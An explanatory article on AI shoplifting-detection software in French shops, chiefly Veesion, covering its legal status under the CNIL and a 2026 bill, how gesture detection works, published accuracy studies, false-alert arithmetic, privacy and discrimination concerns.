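# AI shoplifting detection in French supermarkets

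## What happened in French shops in February 2026?

Gesture-detection software analyses footage from a shop's security cameras for movements associated with theft, such as sliding a product into a coat. When it classes a movement as suspicious, it sends staff a short video clip. The practice became international news on 19 February 2026, when Farrant's Euronews article *French supermarkets are turning to AI to catch shoplifters* reported that thousands of French supermarkets were using this kind of AI.

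The fullest account in the report came from Nelson Lopes, who manages a supermarket in Montreuil, just outside Paris. Some of the alerts he gets show only a simple or ambiguous gesture, while the ones that matter show somebody hiding goods or reaching into a bag. "When there's concealment, everyone's on alert, everyone's watching the cameras," Lopes said. Another supermarket operator and a Paris pharmacist, Latifa Gharbi, said the software had saved them money. Farrant contrasted these accounts with the position of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which holds that shops may not use such software without a specific law.

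French shops were already using this technology before that report, though its readers could easily think they had just begun. Veesion, the Paris company at the centre of the story, dates from May 2018, according to Veesion (2022), its submission to a CNIL consultation. The South African news site TechCentral names the founders as Thibault David, Damien Menigaux and Benoît Koenig. They met as students. *Dans ce supermarché, l'IA détecte les vols à l'étalage* (Badets, 2024), an article in the regional daily Sud Ouest, adds that all three had studied artificial intelligence at the École Polytechnique. Koenig had relatives who owned shops in Paris and knew about their losses from theft. The three spent two years developing the product, which puts the first sales at around 2020.

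Badets's July 2024 article was about one of the early customers, a Carrefour Market in the rue Fondaudège in Bordeaux, which opened in 2020 and had used the software for four years. By then Veesion had 100 employees and 3,900 clients in 25 countries, and earned 60% of its revenue outside France, much of it in the United States. Veesion also advertises a $10 million funding round to job applicants. It was already an established exporter when many foreign readers first heard of it in February 2026.

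The legal dispute had begun by March 2022, when the CNIL was consulting on a draft position about cameras with analysis software. Veesion, which was already selling its product, objected sharply to part of the draft. It warned that the wording, if kept, could make businesses like its own illegal overnight and threaten 500 jobs in France.

On 16 February 2026 the National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament, passed a bill to let shops use AI shoplifting detection software as an experiment. Its sponsor, Paul Midy, a member of President Macron's party, was also its rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through committee and reports on it. The version sent to the upper house, the Sénat, would end the experiment on 31 December 2027. The bill was not yet law, so the vote gave the shops in the news reports no new legal cover. But it gave journalists a reason to look at a practice that had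 been going on for about six years.

### How many shops, and which ones

The figure usually given for France is 2,000 to 3,000 shops, but sources disagree about what it counts. Farrant gives it as the number of stores that Veesion has equipped. *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* (Midy, 2026), the report on the bill, gives the same range for all the shops in France that use this kind of software. If other companies also have customers in France, the two statements cannot both be exact. Most likely, one estimate, probably Veesion's, has come into general use.

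Cyrielle Chatelain, who leads the Green group in the Assembly and opposed the bill, asked in committee on 28 January what guaranteed that the true number was not 5,000 or 6,000, since the use was illegal. No authority licenses the software, so there is no official list to check the range against. The 2024 figures allow a rough comparison. If Veesion's clients were split between France and the rest of the world in the same proportion as its revenue, about 1,600 of the 3,900 would have been French, and growth to between 2,000 and 3,000 by early 2026 is plausible. But the comparison is weak because an American client may pay more than a French one, and one client may own several shops.

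Midy puts the number of shops in France at about 300,000, so the 2,000 to 3,000 using AI shoplifting detection make up between 0.7% and 1% of them. Even twice as many would be a minority. The figure doesn't support the claim that thousands of supermarkets use it, because it counts stores of every kind, and one of the users in the same report is a pharmacy.

It is harder to say which chains are involved. The Bordeaux shop is a Carrefour franchise, which means an independent business runs it under the chain's brand. Koenig told Badets that the founders had wanted a product within reach of small independents and franchisees as well as large groups. The reports from Montreuil and Paris also describe individual shops, without naming a chain. These accounts suggest that the shopkeeper has usually decided to install the software. The Carrefour name on a shop does not show that the chain's head office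 chose the software or knew about it.

Chatelain, who opposes the bill, told the committee that the demand came mainly from big retail, through Perifem, a trade body whose members she said include Carrefour, Monoprix and Casino. She and the centrist member Philippe Latombe predicted that small shops would be unable to afford the technology. Her claim about big retail has some support, since Veesion endorsed Perifem's legal analysis in 2022 and cited an opinion poll that Perifem had co-sponsored. But retailers that lobby for the technology are not necessarily the ones using it, and the prediction about small shops fits poorly with what reporters found. The businesses using it include the Bordeaux supermarket, which has 800 square metres of floor, and Gharbi's pharmacy.

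Two corporate announcements from the same fortnight make adoption look more centralised than it is. On 13 February, SPAR International (2026) announced a partnership with Veesion under which the operators that license the SPAR name in many countries "can avail of" the software. The announcement does not require them to install it, give a number of stores, or mention France. TechCentral had reported in June 2024 that Veesion already served ten outlets in South Africa, including some SPARs. The agreement shows that an international retail group was willing to associate itself publicly with Veesion three days before the Assembly voted, but it does not show how many French SPAR shops, if any, have the software.

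The other announcement, made on 18 February, the day before the Euronews report, concerned Carrefour itself. *Carrefour et Vusion s'allient pour déployer le magasin intelligent à grande échelle* (2026) sets out a plan to digitise all the group's French hypermarkets and supermarkets by 2030, with electronic price labels, smart shelf rails and cameras "pilotées par l'IA" (run by AI). This one is a head-office decision covering the whole chain. But the two companies say the cameras are meant to make shops run more efficiently and improve the customer's visit. They do not list theft detection as a purpose, so the plan is not grounds for counting Carrefour's supermarkets among the shops that use gesture-detection software.

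Veesion has competitors in France, although they have received little press coverage. *Nacera Bekhat, CNIL* (Baqué, 2025), an interview with the CNIL official responsible for the digital economy, mentions Veesion as one of several vendors of smart cameras for shops. Midy told the committee that he had heard evidence from the companies that make these products in France. Neither passage gives the rivals' names, and their market share is unknown. Midy added that some French shopkeepers use facial recognition, a different product that identifies people by their faces, and he wanted the bill to restate that it is illegal. Veesion says its software analyses only gestures.

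### The cameras that were already there

Gesture-detection software needs cameras, which the shop usually already has. The rules for ordinary shop cameras are fairly settled. Under a law of January 1995, a shop may film its premises if it is particularly exposed to assault or theft. According to Midy, the shopkeeper applies to the prefect, the state's representative in the department (in Paris, the prefect of police), who decides after hearing a departmental commission. The authorisation lasts five years, is renewable, and sets how long the shop may keep its recordings, up to a maximum of one month. Filming the pavement just outside is covered by separate rules, which also require the shopkeeper to inform the mayor.

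Hardly anybody watches these cameras. In a typical small shop, Midy told the committee, the pictures appear on a screen beside the till. The cashier is busy serving customers or answering the telephone, and the thefts happen in the awkward corners at the back. The Bordeaux supermarket has about thirty cameras. No cashier can follow thirty pictures while scanning groceries, and most small businesses cannot afford to pay someone just to watch the screen. The recordings may help after somebody notices a theft, but they do little about unnoticed thefts. Veesion sells software that processes every picture continuously, so that staff look only when an alert arrives.

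In a position published in July 2022, which Midy quotes, the CNIL defined "augmented" cameras as cameras linked to software that automatically extracts information from the video stream. It said that adding such software changes the nature of the device, although shopkeepers can see it as a modest addition to equipment that the prefect has already approved. Lawyers and politicians in France often use a broader term, algorithmic video surveillance, for any software that automatically analyses camera images. The term covers both the software in a corner shop and the systems that Parliament authorised for the 2024 Olympic Games, which could signal an abandoned bag or a surge in a crowd.

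The CNIL's view matters because the authority enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of personal data, and footage of an identifiable shopper is personal data. It can investigate, order an organisation to comply and impose fines. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists 83 sanctions and 143 compliance orders for 2025, with fines totalling almost €487 million, though the main subjects were cookies, the monitoring of employees and data security. According to Baqué, 19% of the complaints the CNIL received in 2024 concerned retail.

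### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- May 2018: David, Menigaux and Koenig found Veesion.
- About 2020: After two years of development, Veesion has its first customers, among them the Carrefour Market in Bordeaux.
- March 2022: Veesion objects to the CNIL's draft position on augmented cameras.
- July 2022: The CNIL publishes the final position.
- May 2023: Parliament authorises algorithmic video surveillance at large public events, as an experiment tied to the Paris Olympics. Shops are not covered.
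- 21 June 2024: The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, issues a decision on the shop software. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by a digital rights group that campaigns against the technology, cites it as a finding of illegality.
- 28 January 2026: The Assembly's law committee rewrites Midy's bill as a temporary experiment and adopts it.
- 13 February 2026: SPAR International announces its agreement with Veesion.
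- 16 February 2026: The National Assembly passes the bill, which goes to the Senate.
- 19 February 2026: Euronews reports on the Montreuil supermarket.
- July 2026: With the bill waiting in the Senate, Midy, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° 844*, propose adding its contents to a government security bill known as RIPOST. The Assembly agrees, but a joint committee of the two houses takes the measure out again. Parliament then adopts RIPOST without it.
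- 14 August 2026: The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws against the Constitution, upholds most of RIPOST, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports. The law has appeared in the official gazette by 1 September, according to Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d'azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026).
- 9 September 2026: La Quadrature du Net describes Midy's original bill as stalled and says that shops are still installing the software in large numbers.
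- December 2026: No further vote on the bill has come to light.

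## How does the software turn camera footage into an alert?

Miguel Inocentes, who handles the South African market for Veesion, told TechCentral that the company's software is a model with three layers. One detects people, one detects products on the shelves, and the last detects gestures and picks out the suspicious ones. *Our technology*, a page on Veesion's website, calls the method "Deep Learning Video", meaning that a neural network (a program that derives its rules from examples) was trained on video to recognise gestures. The company does not appear to have released the network's design, a description of the training footage, or results on a test set that outsiders could use.

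Researchers elsewhere have published descriptions of systems that do a similar job, including the individual settings. Their papers show how the steps can work, though Veesion may do any of them differently.

### From the camera to the phone

When a shopper takes a bottle from a shelf and slides it under a jacket, the overhead camera records this as a series of still images, or frames, perhaps fifteen a second. In a shop with Veesion's software, the frames go to a server about the size of a computer, which plugs into the existing camera system.

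The software first has to find the people in the footage. *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this with footage from a shop in the United States. One program draws a box around each person in each frame. Another links the boxes from frame to frame and gives each person a number that lasts until they leave the picture. A third marks 17 points on the body, including the wrists, shoulders and hips. Shelves often hide shoppers, so the researchers estimated missing positions from the frames on either side, smoothed the result, and left out the parts of the shop that each camera covered badly.

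The software reduces the shopper to a moving stick figure. One wrist goes out to the shelf, comes back to the chest and stays there for a moment. The figure doesn't show whether the hand is holding a bottle, and somebody zipping up a coat could move in much the same way. Product detection helps to tell the two apart. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) describes a system called Paza, which has explicit rules for combining bodies and objects. Paza singles out a shopper who has been in view for at least three seconds and meets at least one further condition: an object is within about arm's reach, a wrist is close to the middle of the body, or an object that was near the shopper has disappeared. Someone hiding a bottle under a jacket would probably meet all of these conditions, but plenty of honest shoppers would meet at least one. The rules are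 loose on purpose, because they only decide which moments get a closer analysis that takes more computing power.

Paza takes five images from the previous five seconds and sends them to a general-purpose AI model that can interpret pictures. Paza instructs the model to compare the images in order and check, for instance, whether an item in the first has disappeared by the third. The model returns a confidence score between 0 and 100. Veesion presumably uses its own trained network, but the output must be a similar score for how suspicious the movement is. The system alerts staff only if the score passes a threshold.

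In the Bordeaux supermarket that Sud Ouest described, the manager's phone showed a Telegram message, "Geste suspect proche du corps" (suspicious gesture close to the body), with a ten-second clip of a customer slipping a cheese into a coat. The security guard received the same clip. The guard's next step would depend on whether the customer took the cheese out at the till or "forgot" to pay for it. Midy likewise writes in the report on the bill that the software signals a movement, and the shopkeeper analyses the sequence and acts. At the moment of the alert, the software has detected only that somebody hid something. If a shopper with full hands tucks a bottle into a jacket and later pays for it, the software has detected the gesture correctly, but the alert about theft is false.

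Alerts need to arrive quickly because the customer may be at the door within a minute or two. Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*, measured a delay of about 20 seconds when they ran six video pipelines at once. Yagersew's test took 64 seconds per clip through a shared online service, and Yagersew expects half a second to three seconds on a dedicated machine. No comparable measurement of Veesion's software was found.

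Veesion's software detects more than ten gestures, and a shop can choose which ones to use on each camera, according to Veesion's *Our solution*. Hiding goods under clothing gets priority in alerts, according to the company's *What actions are detected by an intelligent shoplifting prevention solution*. Koenig told Sud Ouest that the Bordeaux cameras also pick up customers putting an object into a bag, removing a product from its packaging, or grabbing many items in quick succession.

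### Learning from thefts, or from ordinary shopping

The hard part is the score. Researchers have two main ways of producing it, and they differ in what the network learns from.

A classifier learns from clips that people have labelled as theft or normal. Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. This requires many videos of theft, which shops seldom share, so researchers have mostly filmed their own. Rashvand and colleagues compared four earlier datasets, three of them staged. The staged dataset with the most thefts has 450 theft clips and 450 normal clips, all filmed from one camera angle. Boys played the thieves and hid goods in four ways agreed beforehand. The fourth dataset, UCF-Crime, contains real footage from the internet, but only 50 of its 1,900 videos show shoplifting.

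*Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) describes a classifier of this type. It detects snatching rather than shoplifting, but the same method applies to both. Developers record clips, label them as robbery or not, and train a program to tell them apart. The program runs on a small, cheap computer that could be installed in a shop.

An anomaly detector can be trained without examples of theft. It learns from ordinary shopping, which every shop camera records all day, and scores new movements by how much they differ from it. *Shopformer* (Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses only body positions. One network compresses a sequence of positions into short codes, and a second, a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots), tries to reproduce those codes. Because the transformer was trained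 only on normal shoppers, it should reproduce the codes for walking, browsing and reaching more accurately than those for putting a bottle under a jacket. The suspicion score is the average squared difference between the original and reproduced codes.

Shopformer was trained on PoseLift, a dataset that the same group had made from the American shop's cameras. Its 155 videos total just over an hour, and 43 of them show real thefts. Yao and colleagues later built a much larger dataset, RetailS, with almost 20 million frames of normal shopping from ten days in a shop. Its test data has 53 real thefts, which the shop's security team collected over two years, and 898 thefts that researchers acted out in front of 15 of the shop's shelves.

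Yagersew's system, which belongs to neither group, uses a general-purpose model to assess the images. The model was not trained on theft and relies on written instructions and its earlier training on images.

The papers use different measures. The usual measure for anomaly detectors is AUC-ROC, the chance that the program gives a random theft frame a higher suspicion score than a random normal frame. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. Yagersew reports precision, the share of alerts that concern real thefts, and recall, the share of thefts that set off an alert.

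| Study | Test material | Real or staged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashvand and colleagues, PoseLift | 43 thefts | Real | AUC-ROC 67.5 (best of three existing models) |
| Rashvand and colleagues, Shopformer | The same 43 thefts | Real | AUC-ROC 69.2 |
| Yao and colleagues, RetailS | 898 thefts | Staged | AUC-ROC 88.1 (best result) |
| Yao and colleagues, RetailS | 53 thefts | Real | AUC-ROC 63.2 (best result) |
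| Yagersew | 169 clips, 86 with thefts | Staged | Precision 89.5%, recall 59.3% |
| *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition* | 47 clips, 17 with snatching | Recorded for the study | 73.3% of harmless clips classed correctly |

The two RetailS rows are the most informative comparison. The same type of model, in the same shop, scores about 25 points lower on real thefts than on staged ones. Yao and colleagues attribute this to changes in the cameras, the layout and the way people shop. Another likely reason is that real thieves try to hide what they are doing, while a researcher playing a thief has less reason to. Either way, a sales demonstration in which an employee pockets a bottle in front of the camera is weak evidence of how well the software would catch real thefts.

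RetailS has about 370 times as many training frames of ordinary shopping as PoseLift, but with them the best model's score on real thefts rose only from 61.4 to 63.2. This small gain doesn't suggest that the problem is simply a shortage of such footage.

Shopformer's lead over the older models is also less certain than it seems. Its designers tried eight sizes for the codes, and the sizes just above and below the best one scored only about 62. PoseLift has thefts only in its test set, so they appear to have chosen the best version using the same clips on which they reported its score, which tends to inflate the score. On a second measure, AUC-PR, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, Shopformer scored 44.5, compared with about 40 for guessing and 84.1 for one of the older models.

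These numbers can't be taken as Veesion's. The PoseLift and RetailS models work from stick figures alone, which can lead to false alarms. In the PoseLift paper, the best model flagged a person who took a phone out of a pocket and used it. A system that also detects products is more likely to get such cases right, and years of footage from customers' shops would help too. Veesion's software probably does better than the academic models on real thefts, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

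Yagersew's precision looks far better, and the method is promising given that it needed no theft footage, but the test was easy. The clips appear to come from a dataset that Rashvand and colleagues say was filmed from a single angle and not in a real shop. About half of them show thefts, which makes high precision much easier to reach than in a supermarket where nearly everyone is honest. Yagersew attributes the low recall to the test's use of five evenly spaced images per clip, which could miss the moment of the theft, and expects a live system to catch more. That is plausible, but Yagersew has not published a live trial.

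### Where to set the threshold

Each of these systems produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger a phone alert. Raising this threshold means fewer innocent people are flagged, but more thefts are missed. Reducing both kinds of error requires more accurate scores.

Shopformer gives an idea of how steep the exchange can be. Its equal error rate, the point at which the two kinds of error are equally common, is 0.38. At that setting it misses 38% of the theft frames and wrongly flags 38% of the normal ones. A shop could not live with that many false alarms, so it would have to raise the threshold and accept that most thefts would go undetected. (A frame is not an alert, since a working system would combine many frames before sending anything, so these percentages say nothing direct about how many alerts a shop would get.)

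Yao and colleagues tested two rules for choosing the threshold. The common one picks the value that gives the highest F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. F1 leaves out the innocent movements that the system correctly ignores. The other rule adds specificity, S, the share of normal footage that raises no alarm, and maximises 3/(1/P + 1/R + 1/S). A low value for any of the three lowers this combined score, so a threshold that catches thieves by flagging many innocent shoppers scores poorly. In Yagersew's test, for example, precision of 89.5%, recall of 59.3% and specificity of 92.8% give an F1 of 0.71 and a combined score of 0.77. The second rule did better in 9 of Yao and colleagues' 12 comparisons.

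They also tried resetting the threshold each time they retrained the model on fresh footage, once or twice a day. The scores improved by 1% or 2%, but the rate of false alarms varied widely from one period to the next. They recommend retraining the model but keeping the threshold fixed. This makes sense for a shop, because a guard who gets five alerts one day and fifty the next will soon stop opening them.

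It is not clear whether Veesion's customers can change the threshold themselves. They can switch off individual gestures, and the company suggests doing so for bags in stores where shoppers bring their own. This cuts false alerts, but the software then sends no alert when the shopper drops the bottle into a rucksack.

### Gestures and faces

Gesture-detection software flags actions, such as somebody in aisle four putting something under a jacket. Reports about AI in shops often confuse it with facial recognition, which identifies people, such as someone staff caught in March. A facial recognition system measures a face, turns the measurements into a string of numbers, and compares them with the numbers for people on a list. Gesture detection needs no list, so it can flag a first-time thief whom facial recognition would miss, but it does not flag a known thief who comes in and pays for their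 shopping.

Since at least 2022, Veesion has defended its software by saying that it analyses movements and does not identify people. That year it told the CNIL that it used neither facial recognition nor customer tracking, kept no record of identity, and could not follow a particular customer even after a theft. "It just cares about how your body parts move over time," Koenig said of the algorithm in NDTV's *This AI Tech Catches Shoplifters Before They Even Steal Anything*. In an interview published by the investment firm Verve Ventures, the company described its product as a "no-memory" system that would not connect three suspicious gestures made by one person in front of three cameras.

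The claim of "no tracking" is credible as a description of the software, but it can only mean that the software doesn't track people from one camera to the next, or from one visit to the next. To analyse a gesture, a program has to follow a body for a second or two, and the academic systems do this by giving each person in view a temporary number.

Staff receive a clip that shows the real customer, not a stick figure, and they can remember who they see. Veesion now advertises that its product deters repeat offenders and that up to 60% of incidents involve repeat visitors, a figure it bases on "observed customer data". Software that keeps no record of individuals could not have produced that figure by itself. The simplest explanation is that staff recognise people in the clips. If so, shops can use alerts to build up knowledge of individuals without facial recognition, and the "no-memory"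 description leaves out what staff remember. Whether body-movement data are themselves biometric under the GDPR is a separate legal question.

### Where the footage goes and who watches it

Since the server sits in the shop, much of the analysis may well happen there, but the clips are sent elsewhere. In Bordeaux they went through Telegram, an outside messaging service. Veesion's current app, which runs on phones and on the web, combines alerts from all of a retailer's shops, so the clips or copies of them must be reachable over the internet. No published account has come to light of where Veesion stores them or for how long. According to NDTV, the company claims that its system does not need to store personal data to spot potential shoplifters. That may be true of the step that scores gestures, but it is hard to reconcile with an app that contains short videos of shoppers, unless the app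 deletes the videos quickly or hides the shoppers' faces.

Some of this footage probably helps to train the software. Yagersew, writing about a competitor from the outside, says that Veesion's model learned from theft footage collected in shops since 2018. This fits with what Veesion tells customers. The company asks staff to rate each alert and says that the ratings improve the system's performance, so a guard who marks a clip as a theft or a mistake is labelling data. Staff can rate only the alerts they get, so this feedback is much better at teaching the software to drop false alerts than to find the thefts it missed.

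Besides shop staff, the software relies on annotators, workers who label images so that a network can learn from them. In Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025), a journalist who investigated the French computer vision industry describes meeting annotators in Madagascar who had worked on Veesion's software. The journalist identified them through information on Veesion's website. The arrangement is not unusual. The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech’s AI ambitions* describes how French companies sell AI models and Malagasy workers supply the labels, often under managers whom the French clients appointed.

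In July 2024, a La Quadrature du Net article about Veesion and "faux algorithmes" (fake algorithms) raised the more serious possibility that people, not software, had been reviewing the footage. The reviewers might be labelling old clips to train the software, which is ordinary practice. They might be checking new alerts before the shop receives them, in which case the shop is paying partly for human judgement. Or they might be watching the cameras live, with little or no working software.

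The journalist's account supports the ordinary version. The journalist does not say that the annotators watched live footage or approved alerts. People are also very unlikely to have been watching the cameras in place of software by 2022, when Veesion already served more than 2,000 shops, according to Silicon Republic's *Veesion* (2022). If each shop had only ten cameras (the Bordeaux supermarket has about thirty) and one worker could follow twenty screens, Veesion would have needed about 1,000 people watching at any one time. By comparison, one of the oldest annotation companies in Antananarivo, which the journalist does not link to Veesion, can employ up to 300.

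Veesion could have used people to check its alerts. The company said in 2022 that it detected more than 100,000 suspicious gestures a month, or about 50 for each shop. At ten seconds a clip, that comes to some 280 hours of video, roughly what two full-time employees could watch in a month. Even with night shifts, time to decide and a larger number of raw detections to sift through, a modest team could have done the work. Human checking would have been cheap and technically easy, and it would have made the alerts look more accurate than the software alone could make them. That is a reason to ask whether Veesion used human checkers, but it is not evidence that it did.

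There is no known direct reply from Veesion to La Quadrature du Net. In its general descriptions, Veesion says that AI analyses the video and the alerts go to the shop's own staff, and it mentions no one in between. The CNIL's files may contain better evidence, because an inspector who followed a clip from the camera to the phone would have seen whether it went to anyone else first. The journalist obtained the CNIL's opinions and investigation reports on Veesion through a freedom-of-information request.

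## How often do the alerts point at innocent shoppers?

There is no known independent error rate for gesture-detection software in French shops. The public evidence consists of a critical judgement from the CNIL, a flattering percentage from Veesion, and what shopkeepers such as Lopes tell reporters.

The CNIL wrote that it lacked convincing enough evidence that the advantage Veesion's product gave shopkeepers against theft outweighed the drawbacks of a "grand nombre de fausses alertes" (large number of false alerts). Chatelain, Regol and colleagues (2026) quoted this sentence in *Amendement n° 11*, which proposed that a shop should first have to show that less intrusive measures had failed. The Assembly rejected the amendment. Chatelain had also quoted the CNIL's words in committee on 28 January, but she did not name or date the document either time. The original is probably among the CNIL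 files obtained by the journalist who met Veesion's annotators, but no public copy is known. There is little reason to doubt the wording, but without the document it is unclear how many alerts the CNIL examined, in which shops or in which year, and the software may well have improved since.

The CNIL weighed the false alerts against a benefit it considered unproven, so better evidence of reduced theft could change its conclusion even if the number of false alerts stayed the same.

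Veesion's percentage looks much better. Koenig told Business Insider that shops using the software had considered more than 85% of alerts relevant, according to SAN's *Stores test AI-powered shoplifting prediction software*, an American news article. The article doesn't define "relevant", and a guard may well find a clip of a hidden cheese relevant even if the customer later pays for it. Precision could therefore be well below 85% without making Koenig's statement untrue. Shop staff presumably supplied the ratings, and they may never learn whether the customer paid. The article also gives no sample size.

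### Why rare theft makes false alerts common

In a hypothetical shop, 10 of 1,000 visitors steal. The software detects 90% of the thefts, so staff get nine alerts about thieves. If 5% of the 990 honest visitors also trigger an alert, staff get about 50 false alerts, and only about 15% of all alerts concern a theft. If 0.5% of the honest visitors trigger one, staff get about five false alerts, and the share that concern a theft rises to about 65%.

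| Honest visitors who trigger an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | about 50 | about 15% |
| 0.5% | 9 | about 5 | about 65% |
| 0.16% | 9 | fewer than 2 | about 85% |

The last row shows that the software would have to wrongly flag fewer than two honest visitors in every thousand for 85% of the alerts in this shop to concern real thefts.

If t is the share of visitors who steal, d the share of thefts that the software detects, and f the share of honest visitors who trigger an alert, then precision is dt / (dt + f(1 − t)). Honest visitors outnumber thieves by 99 to one in the example, so f affects precision far more than d does. Software that detected every theft would raise precision in the first row only from 15% to 17%, while halving the share of honest visitors flagged would raise it to 27%. If only one visitor in 1,000 steals, the precision of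 the good system in the second row falls to about 15%.

The share of visitors who steal varies between shops, and nobody has measured it well. A shopkeeper can therefore learn little from another shop's percentage of false alerts.

The share of honest visitors wrongly flagged can be much higher than the share of gestures wrongly flagged, because a customer filling a basket may reach for a shelf, check a phone and open a bag dozens of times. Yagersew's system wrongly flagged 7.2% of the normal clips in its staged test. At that rate, if a visit included 20 such gestures and the errors were independent, about 78% of honest visitors would set off at least one alert. Real errors are not independent, since one customer's habits may cause several of them, so the true figure would be lower. Still, software for a real shop needs a far lower error rate per gesture than would seem good in a laboratory.

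Veesion's figures for 2022 work out at about 50 alerts a month for each shop, which suggests that its alerts are fairly rare. If the invented shop has its 1,000 visitors every day and opens 26 days a month, 50 alerts would concern about 0.2% of visits. Even if all of them were false, the software would be flagging very few honest people. But if 1% of visitors steal, the shop has 260 thefts a month. Alerts would then be rare because the software misses most of the thieves, since 50 alerts can reveal at most a fifth of the thefts.

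These are averages, and a busy supermarket surely gets more alerts than a pharmacy, but they don't fit well with Chatelain's prediction in committee that shopkeepers would face constant alerts while trying to serve customers. They fit the CNIL's "large number" better. If 15% of that year's roughly 100,000 monthly alerts were irrelevant, Veesion's customers together received about 15,000 irrelevant alerts a month. The average shopkeeper would have seen seven or eight of these and might not have minded, but a data protection authority has reason to count all of them, because each is a short video of somebody who had probably done nothing wrong.

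### What the Olympic experiment found

The best official evidence on algorithmic video surveillance in France comes from an experiment outside shops, tied to the 2024 Olympic Games. The Paris police prefecture, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used software to search camera footage for eight types of event. They tried it for much the same reason a corner shop would, which is that staff can't watch every camera. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

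The Comité d'évaluation, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, evaluated the results in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Its members visited the sites and heard from the operators, though they had little time and mostly studied the software of one company, Wintics. They found large differences between types of event.

| Event | The committee's verdict on detection |
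|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden or sensitive area | Broadly satisfactory |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory |
| Too many people in one place | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain, in need of improvement |
| Abandoned object | Uneven |
| Firearm | Uneven |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

The CNIL told Midy in written answers that the software had mistaken street furniture for abandoned objects, flashing emergency lights for fires, and the pavement for a person lying on it. Chatelain repeated these examples to the committee, whose debate Midy reproduces.

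The software measured crowd density fairly well, but the Comité d'évaluation thought this had been of limited operational value so far. Very few interventions resulted from an AI alert. Police officers were everywhere during the Games and often did not need one. The committee also noted that somebody has to be free to deal with the alerts, and that operators could not see what had triggered them. It called the overall operational value "limité mais réel" (limited but real).

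Politicians have drawn opposing conclusions from this verdict, which is mixed enough to support both. A 2025 Sénat summary describes the results as too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and adds that all four operators praised the technology. Supporters also had concerns about errors. Julien Rancoule, a National Rally deputy who wanted the shop bill to cover more than theft, told the CNIL's president in December 2025 that the evaluation had found a sometimes high number of false alerts, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025).

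Latombe and Midy disagreed about how much of this carries over to supermarkets. Latombe argued in committee that the Olympic software did well at counting people and following their direction, but that shops want it to interpret individuals' tiny gestures, which multiplies the risk of false alerts. Midy replied that both systems analyse behaviour, and that detecting someone falling is very similar to detecting someone taking something out of a pocket.

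Latombe has the stronger argument. A crowd counter can miss ten people in a thousand and still give a useful warning, but gesture-detection software may have one second of footage, partly blocked by a shelf, to distinguish a theft from a customer putting away a phone. Midy's comparison also weakens the case for the bill, because falls were among the events the Olympic software detected worst.

But the Olympic failures are weak evidence against Veesion too. The Olympic operators used different software, filmed outdoors and had little time to adjust the cameras. Errors such as mistaking a pavement for a body may only show that the software needed more work on outdoor scenes. Veesion has had years of shop footage to train its software on, and its customers' cameras film the same shelves every day.

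The evaluation is more useful for showing why the software's accuracy is hard to measure. The Comité d'évaluation found it hard to count the events the software had missed, because nobody had a complete list of what had happened in front of the cameras. The committee also sometimes had trouble deciding whether an alert was true or false. The software performed differently in real use than it had during development. All three problems would arise in a shop, where unnoticed thefts leave no record and a shopper who hides an item may still pay for it at the till.

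### The abandoned trials in Paris shops

Latombe also told the committee that "connected shops" in Paris had tried the technology, both to improve the customer's visit and to reduce theft, and that their promoters had given up because false alerts constantly required a guard to intervene. If true, this would be the most direct evidence against the technology.

Latombe named no shop, company or year, and no other account of these trials is known. Midy did not address them in his reply in committee. The story is plausible, but the trials may have involved something quite different from gesture detection. "Connected shops" could mean shops where cameras register what each customer takes so that nobody has to queue at a till. Such a system has to identify every product in every basket correctly, so its failure would be weak evidence about software that only looks for concealment.

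Another reason for caution is that Latombe presented a mixed result as a failure in the same speech. He said that the Olympic software had failed to detect a weapon taken out of a coat, and that the Vigouroux report explained at length that current technology does not work in this case. Latombe may have had a particular failed test in mind, but the Comité d'évaluation found that performance on firearms was uneven overall. The Paris trials should carry little weight until someone identifies them.

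### Does the software discriminate?

Supporters of the bill say that gesture-detection software could make shops fairer. Midy accepts that AI can reproduce or worsen social biases, but argues that this software does not because it analyses only gestures and ignores skin colour and clothing. A security guard, by contrast, may follow a customer because of either. Koenig makes a similar claim for Veesion in the SAN article: "The algorithm doesn't care about what people look like."

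It is fair to compare the software with guards, since shops already decide whom to watch. A customer whom guards routinely follow might prefer a system that waits for a suspicious movement. If alerts lead guards to rely less on hunches, the software could reduce discrimination.

The claim that the software ignores appearance is harder to accept as it stands. A system that receives only stick figures discards skin colour, but Veesion trains its network on video, and its software also has to recognise products and notice when they disappear under clothing. Loose coats, long dresses and dark fabrics could all affect how well it does this. The software could therefore make more mistakes with some customers than with others, even if nobody at Veesion programmed a rule about appearance.

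Critics in Parliament concentrated on the training data. Chatelain said that AI reflects and amplifies people's stereotypes because people create both it and the data it learns from. She cited warnings from the CNIL and the Défenseure des droits, the official who handles discrimination complaints. Jean-François Coulomme, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, told the committee that such technologies target the same people wherever they operate: the poorest, ethnic minorities and the homeless. La Quadrature du Net's *Dossier VSA* (2023) also lists stigmatising part of the population among the harms of mass surveillance.

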